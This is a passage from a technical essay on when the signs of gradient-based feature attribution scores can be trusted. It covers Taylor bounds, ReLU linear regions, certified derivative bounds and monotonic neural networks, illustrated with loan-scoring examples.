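The size of a gradient score also depends on the feature's unit. Suppose a and b in the logistic regression are an applicant's income and debts, both in units of $10,000. At a = b = 1, the score is 0.393 for income and −0.197 for debts, so income appears to matter twice as much. If the bank records income in units of $1,000 instead, the score for income drops to 0.0393 because each unit is a tenth as large. Debts then appear to matter five times as much as income, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

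In general, if a new unit multiplies a feature's recorded values by a positive constant c, then by the chain rule its derivative is divided by c and keeps its sign. The forecasts do not change either, because a rise of $1,000 in income adds 0.1 × 0.393 in the old units and 1 × 0.0393 in the new ones. Only the ranking changes, and Definition 4 does not cover rankings. A common remedy is to measure every feature in standard deviations, but the ranking then depends on the data set used to compute them.

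More drastic changes of scale can turn a zero score into a non-zero one. If u = x³ replaces x as the feature, σ(x³) becomes σ(u), and the derivative at 0 changes from 0 to 0.25. The classifier's output for every case stays the same, and the new scale preserves the order of the feature's values. The original derivative was zero because small changes near 0 on the x scale have almost no effect. The derivative of σ(x²) is also zero at x = 0, but there the output has a minimum, which remains a minimum on any scale that preserves the order of the values.

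## How far from the input the sign can be trusted

Proposition 1 guarantees that a non-zero gradient score has the right sign within some distance of the input, but it does not specify that distance. If a loan applicant has a positive score for income, whether the sign still holds for a $5,000 raise depends on how quickly the slope of the output can change as her income changes.

### A distance from the second derivative

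Let g be the partial derivative for one feature at the input, and suppose it is not zero. The *second derivative* along that feature is the rate at which the partial derivative itself changes as the feature changes. Suppose its absolute value is never more than M. By Taylor's theorem, changing the feature by h gives

C(x; xᵢ = xᵢ + h) = C(x) + gh + r, with |r| ≤ Mh²/2.

The output moves in the direction of gh as long as r is too small to cancel it. This is certain if Mh²/2 is less than |g||h|, which means

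|h| < 2|g|/M.

The score has the right sign for every non-zero change smaller than 2|g|/M. This is the best bound possible from g and M alone, because a parabola that bends back as sharply as M allows returns to its starting value at exactly that distance.

For the anomaly detector σ(x²), the second derivative is largest in magnitude at x = 0, which gives M = 0.5. At x = −0.5, the score is −0.246, so the bound is 2 × 0.246/0.5 = 0.98. The true distance is 2|x| = 1, because σ(x²) takes the same value only at x and −x.

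This formula shows a small mistake in the example Potyka and colleagues use to illustrate the shrinking distance. For any ε > 0, they take the input −ε/2 and point out that the output is higher at ε than at −ε/2. But ε is 3ε/2 away from that input, outside the permitted distance, and a negative score at −ε/2 is right for every change smaller than ε. The input −ε/4 works instead, because moving from there to ε/2 is a change of only 3ε/4 and raises the output although the score is negative.

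The bound can also be much smaller than the true distance. At x = −3 the detector's output is nearly flat and the score is −0.00074, so the bound is 0.003, although the true distance is 6. A smaller M gives a larger bound here, since the second derivative never exceeds 0.0091 in size between −3.15 and −2.85, which guarantees the sign for changes up to 0.15.

In the applicant example, the model is the logistic regression σ(2a − b), with income a and debts b in units of $10,000. At a = b = 1, the score for income is 0.393. The second derivative along a is at most 0.385 in size, so the bound is 2.04 units, or about $20,400, and a raise of $5,000 is well within it. If the bank records income in units of $1,000 instead, g becomes 10 times smaller and M 100 times smaller, so the bound is 20.4 units, which is still $20,400. Unlike the size of the score, the bound therefore represents the same change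 in income whatever the unit.

M is much harder to find in a deep network. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) surveys methods that compute guaranteed bounds on a network's derivatives, including second derivatives. But for many common networks, no finite M exists.

### Networks made of linear pieces

These networks consist of *ReLU* units, each of which computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z) from a weighted sum z of its inputs. The derivative of ReLU is 0 when z is negative and 1 when z is positive. As long as no unit's z crosses 0, the network is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so its gradient does not change. A *linear region* is a set of inputs for which the same units are active (z > 0). At a boundary between regions, the gradient usually jumps and is undefined.

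This applies to the raw class scores, before the network converts them into probabilities. The sign of a probability's derivative is also constant within a region if there are only two classes, but it can change if there are more.

A small network with one feature shows what happens at a boundary:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1), with the output σ(f(x)).

The slope of f is 0 below x = 0, 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and −1 above x = 1. At x = 0.9 the score is positive, and the nearest boundary, at x = 1, is 0.1 away. The sign correctly predicts that increasing x raises f for twice that distance, because f stays above its starting value until x = 1.1. The distance to the nearest boundary is therefore a safe estimate of how far the sign holds, but it can be too low.

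At x = 1, f has a peak, so neither a positive nor a negative score would be right. Proposition 1 does not apply because f is not differentiable there. Software still returns a score, usually by setting the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0. This gives f a slope of 1 at the peak, and so a positive score, even though any increase in x lowers the output.

The convention can fail even where the function is differentiable. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its derivative is 1, but software that follows the convention returns 0 at x = 0.

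*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that non-differentiable points form a set of measure zero, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost never lands on one. Special inputs can land on one more easily. For example, if the first-layer units have no constant term, an all-zero input puts each of them exactly at its bend.

### How close the nearest boundary is

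Within a region, each unit's z is a linear function of the input. To reach a boundary, some z has to fall or rise to 0. The straight-line distance from the input to the nearest boundary is therefore

the smallest value of |z| / ‖∇z‖ over all the units,

where ‖∇z‖ is the length of the gradient of z with respect to the input. For a change in feature i alone, |∂z/∂xᵢ| replaces ‖∇z‖.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in a network with random weights, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary between linear regions is at least a constant divided by the number of units. They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and measured this distance from 10,000 random points. Throughout training, the average stayed roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units, or about 0.002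 to 0.008 for a network with 192 units. Real training and test images gave similar results.

These distances allow a change in any direction, whereas a gradient score concerns one feature at a time. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, computed distances both for changes in any direction and for changes to a single feature. A linear region is convex, so if it contains the input and another point, it contains the whole segment between them. For single-feature changes, they could therefore test one point in each direction along each feature and search for the largest step that keeps all of these points inside the region.

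They applied this to 10,000 MNIST test images and a fully connected network with 98 per cent accuracy on them. For half of the images, changing some single pixel by 0.0053 or less reached a boundary. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is little more than one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. When all pixels could change together, the median distance was 0.0006. No two of the test images lay in the same region.

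Lee and colleagues measured how far from the input the gradient stays constant. This is only a lower limit on how far a sign holds, because crossing a boundary switches one unit among many, and a pixel's derivative may barely change, let alone change sign.

They also found that training can enlarge the regions if it penalizes boundaries close to the training images. This method raised the median single-pixel distance from 0.0053 to 0.053 with no loss of accuracy, and to 0.16 with a loss of one percentage point. In the second case, some regions contained similar-looking digits from different classes, such as 1s and 7s, so the network applied the same linear function to both. The fastest version of the method took a little over twice as long per training step as ordinary training.

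The benefit was much smaller for a larger network trained on photographs. Computing exact distances for about 270,000 pixel values took too much computation, so Lee and colleagues searched for the largest change in the gradient within a small box around each image. Their training reduced the median of this change by only 6 per cent.

### Certifying a sign over a range

Another approach is to choose a range of inputs first, then try to prove that the partial derivative has the same sign throughout that range. If the derivative is positive at every point between two values of a feature, the output rises steadily as the feature increases from the lower value to the higher one.

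The simplest way to prove this is *interval bound propagation*, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range that must contain it. The derivative of σ(x²) is 2x multiplied by σ′(x²), where σ′ is the derivative of σ. For x between −0.6 and −0.4:

1. 2x lies between −1.2 and −0.8.
2. x² lies between 0.16 and 0.36, so σ′(x²) lies between 0.242 and 0.248.
3. The product lies between −0.298 and −0.194, so the derivative is negative throughout.

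The true range is −0.290 to −0.199. The computed range is wider because step 3 multiplies extremes that occur at different values of x. Such errors accumulate over many layers, until the range includes 0 and no longer determines the sign. *Linear bound propagation* reduces them by bounding quantities with linear functions instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some of the information about how the quantities depend on each other. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, whereas linear bounds give exactly 0. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that linear bounds introduce no error when every step is linear.

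A certificate of this kind may cover only part of the distance over which the score is right. As x increases from −0.5, the derivative of σ(x²) keeps its sign only up to x = 0, but σ(x²) stays below its starting value until x = 0.5, as the negative score predicts.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, extended linear bounds to the derivatives of ReLU networks. They wrote the chain rule as extra steps after the network's own calculation, then propagated bounds through all the steps. If a unit's z stays positive or negative over the chosen range, its derivative is known. If z might cross 0, the method allows the derivative to be anything from 0 to 1, which also covers the points where it is undefined.

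They tested the method on a network that predicts from census data whether someone has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature from its lowest to its highest value in the data and kept the others fixed. The table gives the percentage of people for whom they could prove that the output for high income rises over the whole range. RecurJac is an earlier method that uses intervals for the units that might switch.

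| Feature | Shi and colleagues | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 98% | 95% |
| Education level | 58% | 55% |
| Age | 40% | 32% |
| Capital loss | 7% | 4% |
| Capital gain | 5% | 0% |

For almost everyone in the test, a positive score for working hours stays positive over the feature's whole range. This does not make the network monotonic in working hours, because monotonicity requires the same result for every possible combination of the other features.

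The low figures for capital gains and losses are harder to interpret, because a proof can fail when the bounds are too loose, even if the derivative never changes sign. Shi and colleagues take the figures to mean that the network learned little monotonicity in these features. Splitting the range into short pieces and certifying each one would tighten the bounds, and this takes fairly little computation when only one feature varies. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) describes how to compute linear bounds on a network's derivatives for many regions at once on a graphics processor.

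Computing time rises quickly with network size. Shi and colleagues mainly computed *local Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast the output can change anywhere in a small region. For a three-layer network with 32 units per layer, an exact method found a constant of 12.13 in 16 seconds, and their method gave a bound of 12.28 in 7 seconds. With 64 units per layer, the exact method had not finished after 1,000 seconds. Their method took 137 seconds per image on a six-layer network for small photographs. On a different set of photographs, the average bound for a six-layer network was more than a million. This is probably far above the true value, and such loose bounds may leave many individual signs undecided.

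*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still describes exact methods as limited to small networks and warns that estimates based on sampled gradients are not formal certificates. The tools have become easier to use, though. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how a widely used verification program automatically adds the derivative calculation to the network, then bounds the derivative like any other output.

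*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the present limits for language models. Zhang and colleagues certified which token an attention head (a component that mixes information between tokens) weights most when the numbers representing the tokens shift slightly. This property differs from a derivative's sign but requires similar bounds. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, they certified 41 per cent of cases, taking about 2,700 seconds per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in 91 per cent of cases, so many of the uncertified patterns may well be stable. The shifts were also small. In the paper's calibration, a shift of 0.001 to 0.002 was only 3 to 7 per cent as large as the nearest swap of one token for another. For deeper layers, they estimated one error term by sampling and enlarged it by a safety factor, which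 falls short of a strict proof.

### Gradients that change while the output barely moves

By 2019, several research groups had reported that gradient explanations can differ greatly between almost identical inputs. Lee and colleagues cite one such paper, *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, and attribute the instability to networks having far more parameters than they need. Potyka and colleagues cite two papers on deliberately manipulating the model or its gradients, *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) and *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models Is Manipulable* (2020).

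A small ripple in the output is enough to show why this is possible. Suppose a bank records a feature x to two decimal places, and compare σ(x) with

C(x) = σ(x − 0.01 sin(200πx)).

At every recorded value, the sine is 0 and the two classifiers give the same output, so no test on recorded data could distinguish them. But the slope of the expression in brackets at those values is 1 − 2π ≈ −5.28, so every recorded input gets a negative score, even though moving to any higher recorded value raises the output. A bank could use such a ripple to reverse the sign of a feature's score without changing any decisions.

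Proposition 1 still holds for this classifier. At x = 0 the score is −1.32, and its sign is right for changes smaller than 0.0043, but the nearest recorded value is 0.01 away. The formula 2|g|/M gives 0.0027, so computing it would show that the score gives no information about recorded values. The ripple also makes the gradient fragile. Moving from 0 to 0.005 changes the derivative from −1.32 to 1.82, while the output rises only from 0.500 to 0.501.

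*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes methods that penalise unstable attributions during training, and notes that they offer no theoretical guarantee. The paper's own method guarantees that a certified attribution map stays the same for any change to the image within a given radius. A stable map can still have the wrong signs, so this guarantee does not replace a certificate for the derivative.

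Another remedy is to average signed derivatives over noisy copies of the input, which amounts to blurring the model. For the rippled classifier at x = 0, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 removes almost all of the ripple, and the average is about 0.25. The derivative at x = 0 is negative, so by Proposition 3 this positive score cannot be locally faithful. It is still more useful than the derivative, because its sign is right for every change larger than 0.0043, including every move to another recorded value. *VarGrad*, which Sarpong and Commey include in their survey, uses the variance of the derivatives over noisy copies instead of their average, so it can be used to detect unstable gradients.

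*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the sign of a gradient as describing only the point where it is computed, not the feature's effect. The paper compares methods that combine gradients along a path of inputs. The most accurate and stable methods discard the signs of the individual gradients and use the change in output along the path to determine the sign of each attribution.

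### Whether an explanation should be more stable than its model

Potyka and colleagues attribute the gradient's noisy scores to discrete data. They note that researchers often create "neighbouring" inputs by masking whole words or pixels. A network's output can jump between such inputs, and a faithful explanation should reflect those jumps, so in their view scores need to be robust only if the model is.

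The reply is right that an explanation should not conceal what the model does, but it leaves robustness undefined. If robustness means that small changes in the input barely affect the output, the rippled classifier is a counterexample. Its output stays within 0.0025 of σ(x), yet the sign of its derivative flips about every 0.005. If robustness means that the derivatives themselves are stable, the claim is true almost by definition, since gradient scores are the derivatives. Lee and colleagues explicitly distinguish stable gradients from stable outputs.

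Tests of explanations often rely on stable predictions. For example, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) defines stability by comparing an image with neighbours for which the model's prediction is locally consistent. Two such images can still have different gradients, in which case such a test would penalize an accurate description of the model.

Discrete data cannot fully explain this either. Lee and colleagues also trained a network to identify speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels, which are continuous signals. For half of the recordings, changing a single number by 0.00018 or less reached a region boundary. This shows that a gradient can stop being constant very close to a continuous input. It does not refute Potyka and colleagues, because Lee and colleagues did not test whether any signs changed at the boundary.

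## Why monotonicity extends the guarantee to the whole range

A certified distance around the input may be too short to cover any change a loan applicant could realistically make. She does not need a certified distance if the bank's model is monotonic. Potyka and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that gradient scoring is globally faithful to every differentiable, monotonic classifier, which means that a non-zero score has the right sign for every value of its feature, as long as the other features stay fixed.

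Lenders often want monotonic models anyway. For example, Chen (2023) says in *Can I Trust the Explanations?* that an additional overdue payment should lower a person's credit score. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulators require monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of medicine, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises.

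### The proof

Assume that each feature's range is an interval without gaps, and suppose that feature i has a positive score at the input x.

1. By Proposition 1, every small enough increase in the feature raises the output, and every small enough decrease lowers it.
2. Because the classifier is monotonic, the output either never falls or never rises as the feature increases. Step 1 excludes the second case, so the output never falls anywhere in the range.
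3. Take any value t above xᵢ, however far away, and choose a value y between xᵢ and t that is close enough to xᵢ for step 1. Then C(x) < C(x; xᵢ = y) ≤ C(x; xᵢ = t), where the first inequality comes from step 1 and the second from step 2.
4. For values below xᵢ, the same argument works with the inequalities reversed.

A negative score needs only the mirror image of this argument.

For the logistic regression σ(2a − b), the positive score for income at a = b = 1 therefore gives the correct direction of change in the output for a move to any other income, even where the gradient's estimate of the size of that change is far off.

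The proof uses monotonicity only in feature i. Potyka and colleagues point out that the guarantee therefore holds feature by feature, so a model that is non-monotonic in age can still have globally faithful scores for income. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have no such guarantee even on monotonic models, because they compare the input with a baseline.

### Plateaus and strict monotonicity

A monotonic output can stay flat for a while. Suppose a bank's model is σ(g(x)), where x is income on some scale and

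g(x) = −x² for x < 0, g(x) = 0 for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and g(x) = (x − 1)² for x > 1.

This model is differentiable and its output never falls as x increases. At x = 0.5 the score is zero, and the output stays at 0.5 for every income between 0 and 1, but raising x to 2 increases the output to 0.731. Proposition 2 still holds, because Definition 1 places no condition on a score of zero, but an applicant who took the zero to mean that income is irrelevant would be wrong. A positive score would also be wrong, since a small increase in income has no effect. At x = 1, the upper edge of the plateau, no score is strongly faithful even locally, because raising x slightly changes the output and lowering it slightly does not.

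Potyka and colleagues recognise that plateaus rule out strong faithfulness. To exclude plateaus, they require that the output either is *strictly monotonic* in each feature, meaning it always rises or always falls as the feature increases, or does not depend on that feature. They state that gradient scoring is globally strongly faithful to every strictly monotonic classifier, and that every locally faithful method is strongly faithful under this requirement.

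Both statements are false, and σ(x³) is a counterexample to each. Its output always rises with x, for example from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.731 at x = 1, but its derivative at x = 0 is zero. The method that scores every feature zero is locally faithful to σ(x³) but not strongly faithful at any input. Strict monotonicity does guarantee that some strongly faithful method exists. One such method gives +1 to features that raise the output, −1 to features that lower it and 0 to features that the classifier ignores.

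The correct condition for gradient scoring is that, along every line where one feature varies over its range and the others stay fixed, either the derivative is never zero or the output is constant. This is necessary because a globally strongly faithful method can give a score of zero at a point on the line only if the output is constant along the whole line.

The condition is also sufficient, so we don't need to assume monotonicity separately. If the derivative were positive at one point of the line and negative at another, the output would have a maximum or minimum between them, where the derivative would be zero. A derivative that is never zero therefore keeps one sign, so the output is strictly monotonic along the line.

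Logistic regression meets this condition. For other strictly monotonic classifiers, the derivative can be zero at some points but not throughout an interval, because the output would be constant there. A user who gets a zero score can therefore find arbitrarily close inputs where the score is nonzero, and its sign gives the feature's direction.

### The exact condition for global faithfulness

The condition in Proposition 2 is sufficient but stronger than necessary. Gradient scoring is globally faithful to a differentiable classifier if and only if the output for each class is monotonic along every line on which only one feature varies.

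The proof of Proposition 2 also proves the "if" half, because every comparison in it is between inputs on the same line. For the "only if" half, suppose the output is not monotonic on some line. Then it rises between some pair of points on the line and falls between another. By the mean value theorem, the line contains a point p with a positive derivative and a point q with a negative one.

- If p is below q, the positive score at p implies that the output is higher at q than at p, while the negative score at q implies that it is higher at p than at q.
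- If q is below p, the positive score at p implies that the output is lower at q than at p, while the negative score at q implies that it is lower at p than at q.

In both cases the two scores contradict each other, so at least one of them is not globally faithful. For the anomaly detector σ(x²), x = −0.5 and x = 1 are such a pair, and the negative score at −0.5 is the unfaithful one.

Potyka and colleagues' definition of monotonicity is stricter because it requires the direction of a feature's effect to be the same whatever the other features are. The classifier σ(ab) does not meet this definition. Its derivative with respect to a is b times a positive number, so raising a raises the output when b is positive and lowers it when b is negative. At a = 1, the score for a is 0.210 when b = 2 and −0.210 when b = −2. A model of household finances might contain a term like this, with a as the change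 in interest rates and b as savings minus debts, because higher rates help savers and hurt borrowers.

When only a varies, however, the output of σ(ab) always rises, always falls or stays constant, depending on the fixed value of b. The same holds when only b varies. Gradient scoring is therefore globally faithful to σ(ab). It is even strongly faithful, because a scores zero only when b = 0, and the output is then 0.5 for every a. This contradicts the claim by Potyka and colleagues that no method can be globally faithful to a non-monotonic classifier.

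### Changing several features at once

The stricter definition has an advantage when an applicant changes more than one feature. If a classifier is monotonic in the sense of Potyka and colleagues, and she raises some features that have positive scores and lowers some that have negative ones, the output will rise, however large the changes are. When the changes are made one at a time, the first raises the output, by Proposition 2, and the later ones cannot lower it, because each feature's direction is the same whatever the values of the others.

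For σ(ab), two changes that each raise the output can lower it when made together. At a = 1, b = −1, the output is 0.269, the score for a is −0.197 and the score for b is 0.197. Lowering a to −2 raises the output to 0.881, and so does raising b to 2. Doing both lowers it to σ(−4) = 0.018, because once a is negative, raising b lowers the output. Recomputing the scores after changing a would show this.

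Even with the stricter definition, the signs cannot settle a trade-off in which one change helps and another hurts.

### Effect sizes and sufficient features

Potyka and colleagues note that a monotonic output can still rise quickly in one part of a feature's range and slowly in another. In the logistic regression with b = 1, raising a from 1 to 2 adds 0.222 to the probability, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.006.

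The ranking of features can change as well. For σ(a³ + 0.1b) at a = 0.1, b = 0, the score for b is more than three times the score for a. But raising b by one unit adds 0.025 to the output, while raising a by the same amount adds 0.291, because the effect of a grows rapidly as a increases.

Chen argues that lenders need a further property which compares two features. An extra payment more than two months overdue should always add at least as much to the predicted risk as an extra payment one to two months overdue. Ordinary monotonicity allows a model to penalise the shorter delay more heavily. If a differentiable model does have Chen's property, its gradient scores respect it: apply the comparison to smaller and smaller equal increases in the two features, and in the limit the derivative for the longer delay is at least as large as the other. (Real payments come in whole numbers, so this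 treats the counts as continuous.)

A different question is which features were enough to produce the decision. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, answer it with an algorithm that exploits monotonicity. Their example is a model of student grades with four marks from 0 to 10, for a quiz (Q), an exam (X), homework (H) and an optional research project (R). The final score is

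S = max(0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, R),

and a score of at least 9 earns an A, at least 7 a B, at least 5 a C, at least 4 a D and at least 2 an E. A student with marks of 10, 10, 5 and 0 has a final score of 9.5 and gets an A.

To find a set of marks that guarantees this A, the algorithm tries to free one mark after another. Each time, it sets all the freed marks first to their lowest values and then to their highest. If the grade is the same both times, monotonicity implies that it is the same for all values in between, so the newly freed mark is not needed.

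| Mark freed | Grade at the lowest value | Grade at the highest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | C | A | needed |
| Exam | E | A | needed |
| Homework | A | A | not needed |
| Research project | A | A | not needed |

The quiz and exam marks of 10 are therefore sufficient for the A. The algorithm runs the classifier only twice per feature. It also works for decision trees because it does not need derivatives.

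The gradient of S at this student's marks is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0). Homework has a positive score, which is correct for S, but no homework mark could change the grade. For a student with marks of 5, 5, 5 and 0, the research project also has a score of zero, yet a project mark of 9 would turn a C into an A. S does not change with the project mark until that mark exceeds the weighted average of the other three.

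Marques-Silva and colleagues also look for *contrastive* sets, minimal sets of features that can change the decision if allowed to vary. For the first student, the quiz and the exam are each such a set on their own. Their algorithms return sets from which no feature can be removed, but a different contrastive set might have fewer features.

El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022) prove in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* that finding the smallest sets is NP-complete for monotonic networks whose units switch abruptly between 0 and 1. This means no known method is fast for every such network. For continuous units, they claim that a fast greedy method always finds the smallest set. It ranks the features by their individual effects, then adds them in that order until they settle the decision.

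A small example contradicts this claim. Let the output be min(1, a + b) + 0.9c, with inputs between 0 and 1 and approval above 1.5, and let all three features be 1. Raising a or b alone from 0 to 1 adds 1, and raising c alone adds 0.9, so the greedy method takes a, then b, then c, and returns all three. But a and c are sufficient, because together they give 1.9. The method includes b because it scores each feature separately, even though b adds nothing once a is present.

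The sets it finds can still be informative. On a loan data set with 28 features, the contrastive sets of El Harzli and colleagues had 1.8 features on average, while the sufficient sets had 27.6. A sufficient set has to preserve the decision even if every other feature takes its worst possible value, so for these applicants the sufficient sets included almost every feature and explained little about the decision.

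### Building a monotonic network

The usual way to guarantee monotonicity is to build it into the network. A differentiable function never decreases in any of its inputs exactly when its partial derivatives are never negative. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) applies this standard result to systems that evolve over time. A network's partial derivatives are never negative if all its weights are non-negative and all its *activations*, the functions its units apply to their weighted sums, are increasing. Raising a feature then cannot lower any unit in the first layer, so it cannot lower any unit in the second, and so on up to the output. For a feature such as debts, which should lower the output, the designer first reverses its sign.

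With σ as the activation, the derivative is strictly positive for every feature that has a path of positive weights to the output. Such a network also meets the condition for strong faithfulness, except where rounding produces zeros.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain the drawbacks of this design. Units based on σ have very small derivatives when their weighted sums are large, which slows training. ReLU units avoid that problem, but their slope never decreases as the input grows, and sums with non-negative weights and further ReLU layers preserve this property. The network's raw score can therefore rise faster as income grows but can never level off, although a lender might well expect the first $10,000 to matter more than the tenth $10,000.

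To fix this, Sartor and colleagues alternate ReLU with its mirror image −ReLU(−z), which equals min(0, z) and levels off to the right instead of the left. For example, ReLU(1 + min(0, x − 1)) is 0 below x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. They prove that three hidden layers with alternating activations can fit any monotonic function at any finite number of points. They also show that a four-layer network with ReLU and only non-positive weights can do the same, since each pair of layers reverses the direction twice. Their final design leaves the weights unrestricted. It applies the activation to the input where a weight is positive and to the negated input where a weight is negative, so both parts increase with the input.

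ReLU networks are not differentiable at their bends, and software can return a positive score at a bend where the output peaks. This cannot happen with non-negative weights and these two activations, provided that the software sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0. A positive score then requires a path of units from the feature to the output, each strictly inside the sloping part of its activation. A small enough increase in the feature raises the output along that path, and no other unit can cancel the effect, because no unit's value decreases when the feature increases.

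Some features should stay unconstrained. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a design by Runje and Shankaranarayana in which each feature is marked increasing, decreasing or free, and the marks fix the signs of the weights. Proposition 2 covers only the features marked increasing or decreasing.

For a marked feature, the bank already knows the sign before computing any gradient. It learns from the score whether the feature has an effect at this applicant's input and how fast the output changes there. The sign is new information in a case like σ(ab), or when someone trained the network without constraints and established its monotonicity afterwards.

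### Checking a trained network

Testing can refute monotonicity but cannot prove it, because a dip can lie between the tested inputs. For example, the output of the rippled classifier σ(x − 0.01 sin(200πx)) is higher at each recorded value than at the one before, but falls over part of the interval between them. If a feature's scores have opposite signs at two inputs, the classifier is not monotonic in the sense of Potyka and colleagues. If those inputs also differ only in that feature, gradient scoring is not globally faithful.

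Penalising negative derivatives during training has the same weakness. Sartor and colleagues observe that such penalties usually apply only to the training examples, so the network may violate monotonicity for unusual applicants.

A proof has to cover every input. The derivative bounds that can certify a sign over a small box can in principle cover the whole domain, but they get looser as the box grows. Exact checking is also hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to turn a logical formula into a network that is zero everywhere if nothing satisfies the formula, so a fast, exact test of monotonicity would also solve the famously hard problem of deciding whether a formula can be satisfied. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* reports that checking monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying robustness, so the same solvers apply. Checking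 is harder still for networks with sigmoid-like activations, and the paper gives this as the reason that existing checkers handle only networks made of linear pieces. It considers designing networks to be monotonic a reasonable response.

*SMiLE* (2025) presents an algorithm that repairs monotonicity violations during training and returns an upper bound on the size of any that remain. If the bound is zero, the network is monotonic. A small positive bound could still be useful. Suppose it guarantees that raising income never lowers the probability of approval by more than 0.01, and a $5,000 raise takes an applicant from 0.60 to 0.62. Any larger raise then leaves her probability at 0.61 or above, so the positive sign is also correct for all larger raises.

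### What monotonicity costs in accuracy

A constraint can only reduce a model's fit to its training data, but it may improve predictions on new cases by preventing the model from learning noise. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the net effect on five public credit data sets. He trained models with and without monotonicity constraints, using three software libraries and the same training and test data for each pair. He constrained only features whose direction of effect was clear from economic reasoning, such as debt relative to income.

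The table gives his averages over the three libraries. *AUC* is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so a higher score is worse.

| Data set | Training cases | Constrained features | Relative loss of AUC | Relative rise in Brier score |
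|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest data sets. The Polish companies are the exception. There, the constraints mainly made the predicted probabilities less accurate, which matters to a lender who uses them to set interest rates. Koklev suggests that some of the 41 constraints conflict with the real relationships. Five data sets are too few to separate the effect of many constraints from that of little data. The German test set had only 300 cases, so its results are too noisy to show whether the constraints reduced performance.

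These models were all sums of decision trees, so gradient scoring does not apply to them. The figures suggest what a bank might lose by requiring monotonicity, but the loss could be larger or smaller for a neural network.

There is less direct evidence for neural networks. Sartor and colleagues compared their design only with other monotonic methods. On the loan data set, where 5 of the 28 features have a known direction, their design classified 65.4 per cent of test cases correctly, and a simple network with non-negative weights and σ units reached 65.2 per cent. El Harzli and colleagues made their network monotonic in all 28 features and reached only 60 per cent. They expected lower accuracy because most of those features have no known direction. They also trained for only 10 passes through the data and reset every negative weight to zero after each step, so some of the gap may come from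 the training method.

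## What fails when the classifier is not monotonic

A monotonic model would describe some relationships badly. Besides body weight, Potyka and colleagues mention blood pressure, which can be a warning sign when it is too low or too high. They also mention location, in a model that predicts demand for property from latitude and longitude. Demand may rise and fall many times from north to south, since a popular neighbourhood can border an unpopular one. How much the loss of the global guarantee matters to a user depends on which changes she can make and which outputs she wants.

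### One sign for a fall and a rise

Potyka and colleagues use the anomaly detector σ(x²) to illustrate the problem. If an output above 0.7 counts as acceptance, x must be below −0.92 or above 0.92 to be accepted. As x rises from −0.5 to 0, the output falls from 0.56 to 0.50, then climbs to 0.73 at x = 1. Neither a positive nor a negative score at −0.5 gives the correct direction of change for both the move to 0 and the move to 1.

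The same problem arises at every input x other than 0, because the output is lower at 0 than at x and higher at any point further from 0 than x, on either side. At 0, no non-zero score is even locally faithful, so only the uninformative all-zero method is globally faithful to this classifier.

Whether a score with a fixed sign can be right everywhere depends on the feature's range. If the feature cannot fall below 0, the output only rises as the feature increases, so a positive score is right across the whole range.

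Even when a classifier is not monotonic, its gradient scores can be globally faithful at some inputs. The output of σ(x³ − x) rises until x = −0.58, falls until x = 0.58 and then rises again. At x = 2, every lower value of x gives a lower output and every higher value gives a higher one, so the positive gradient score there is globally faithful. The same is true wherever x is below about −1.15 or above about 1.15. Between those values, no non-zero score is globally faithful. A user can't tell from the score alone which case applies, and would also need to know the shape of the output.

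### When the sign is right and the advice is bad

*Recourse* is a change the user can make that gets her the decision she wants. A score can have the correct local sign and still be a poor guide to recourse.

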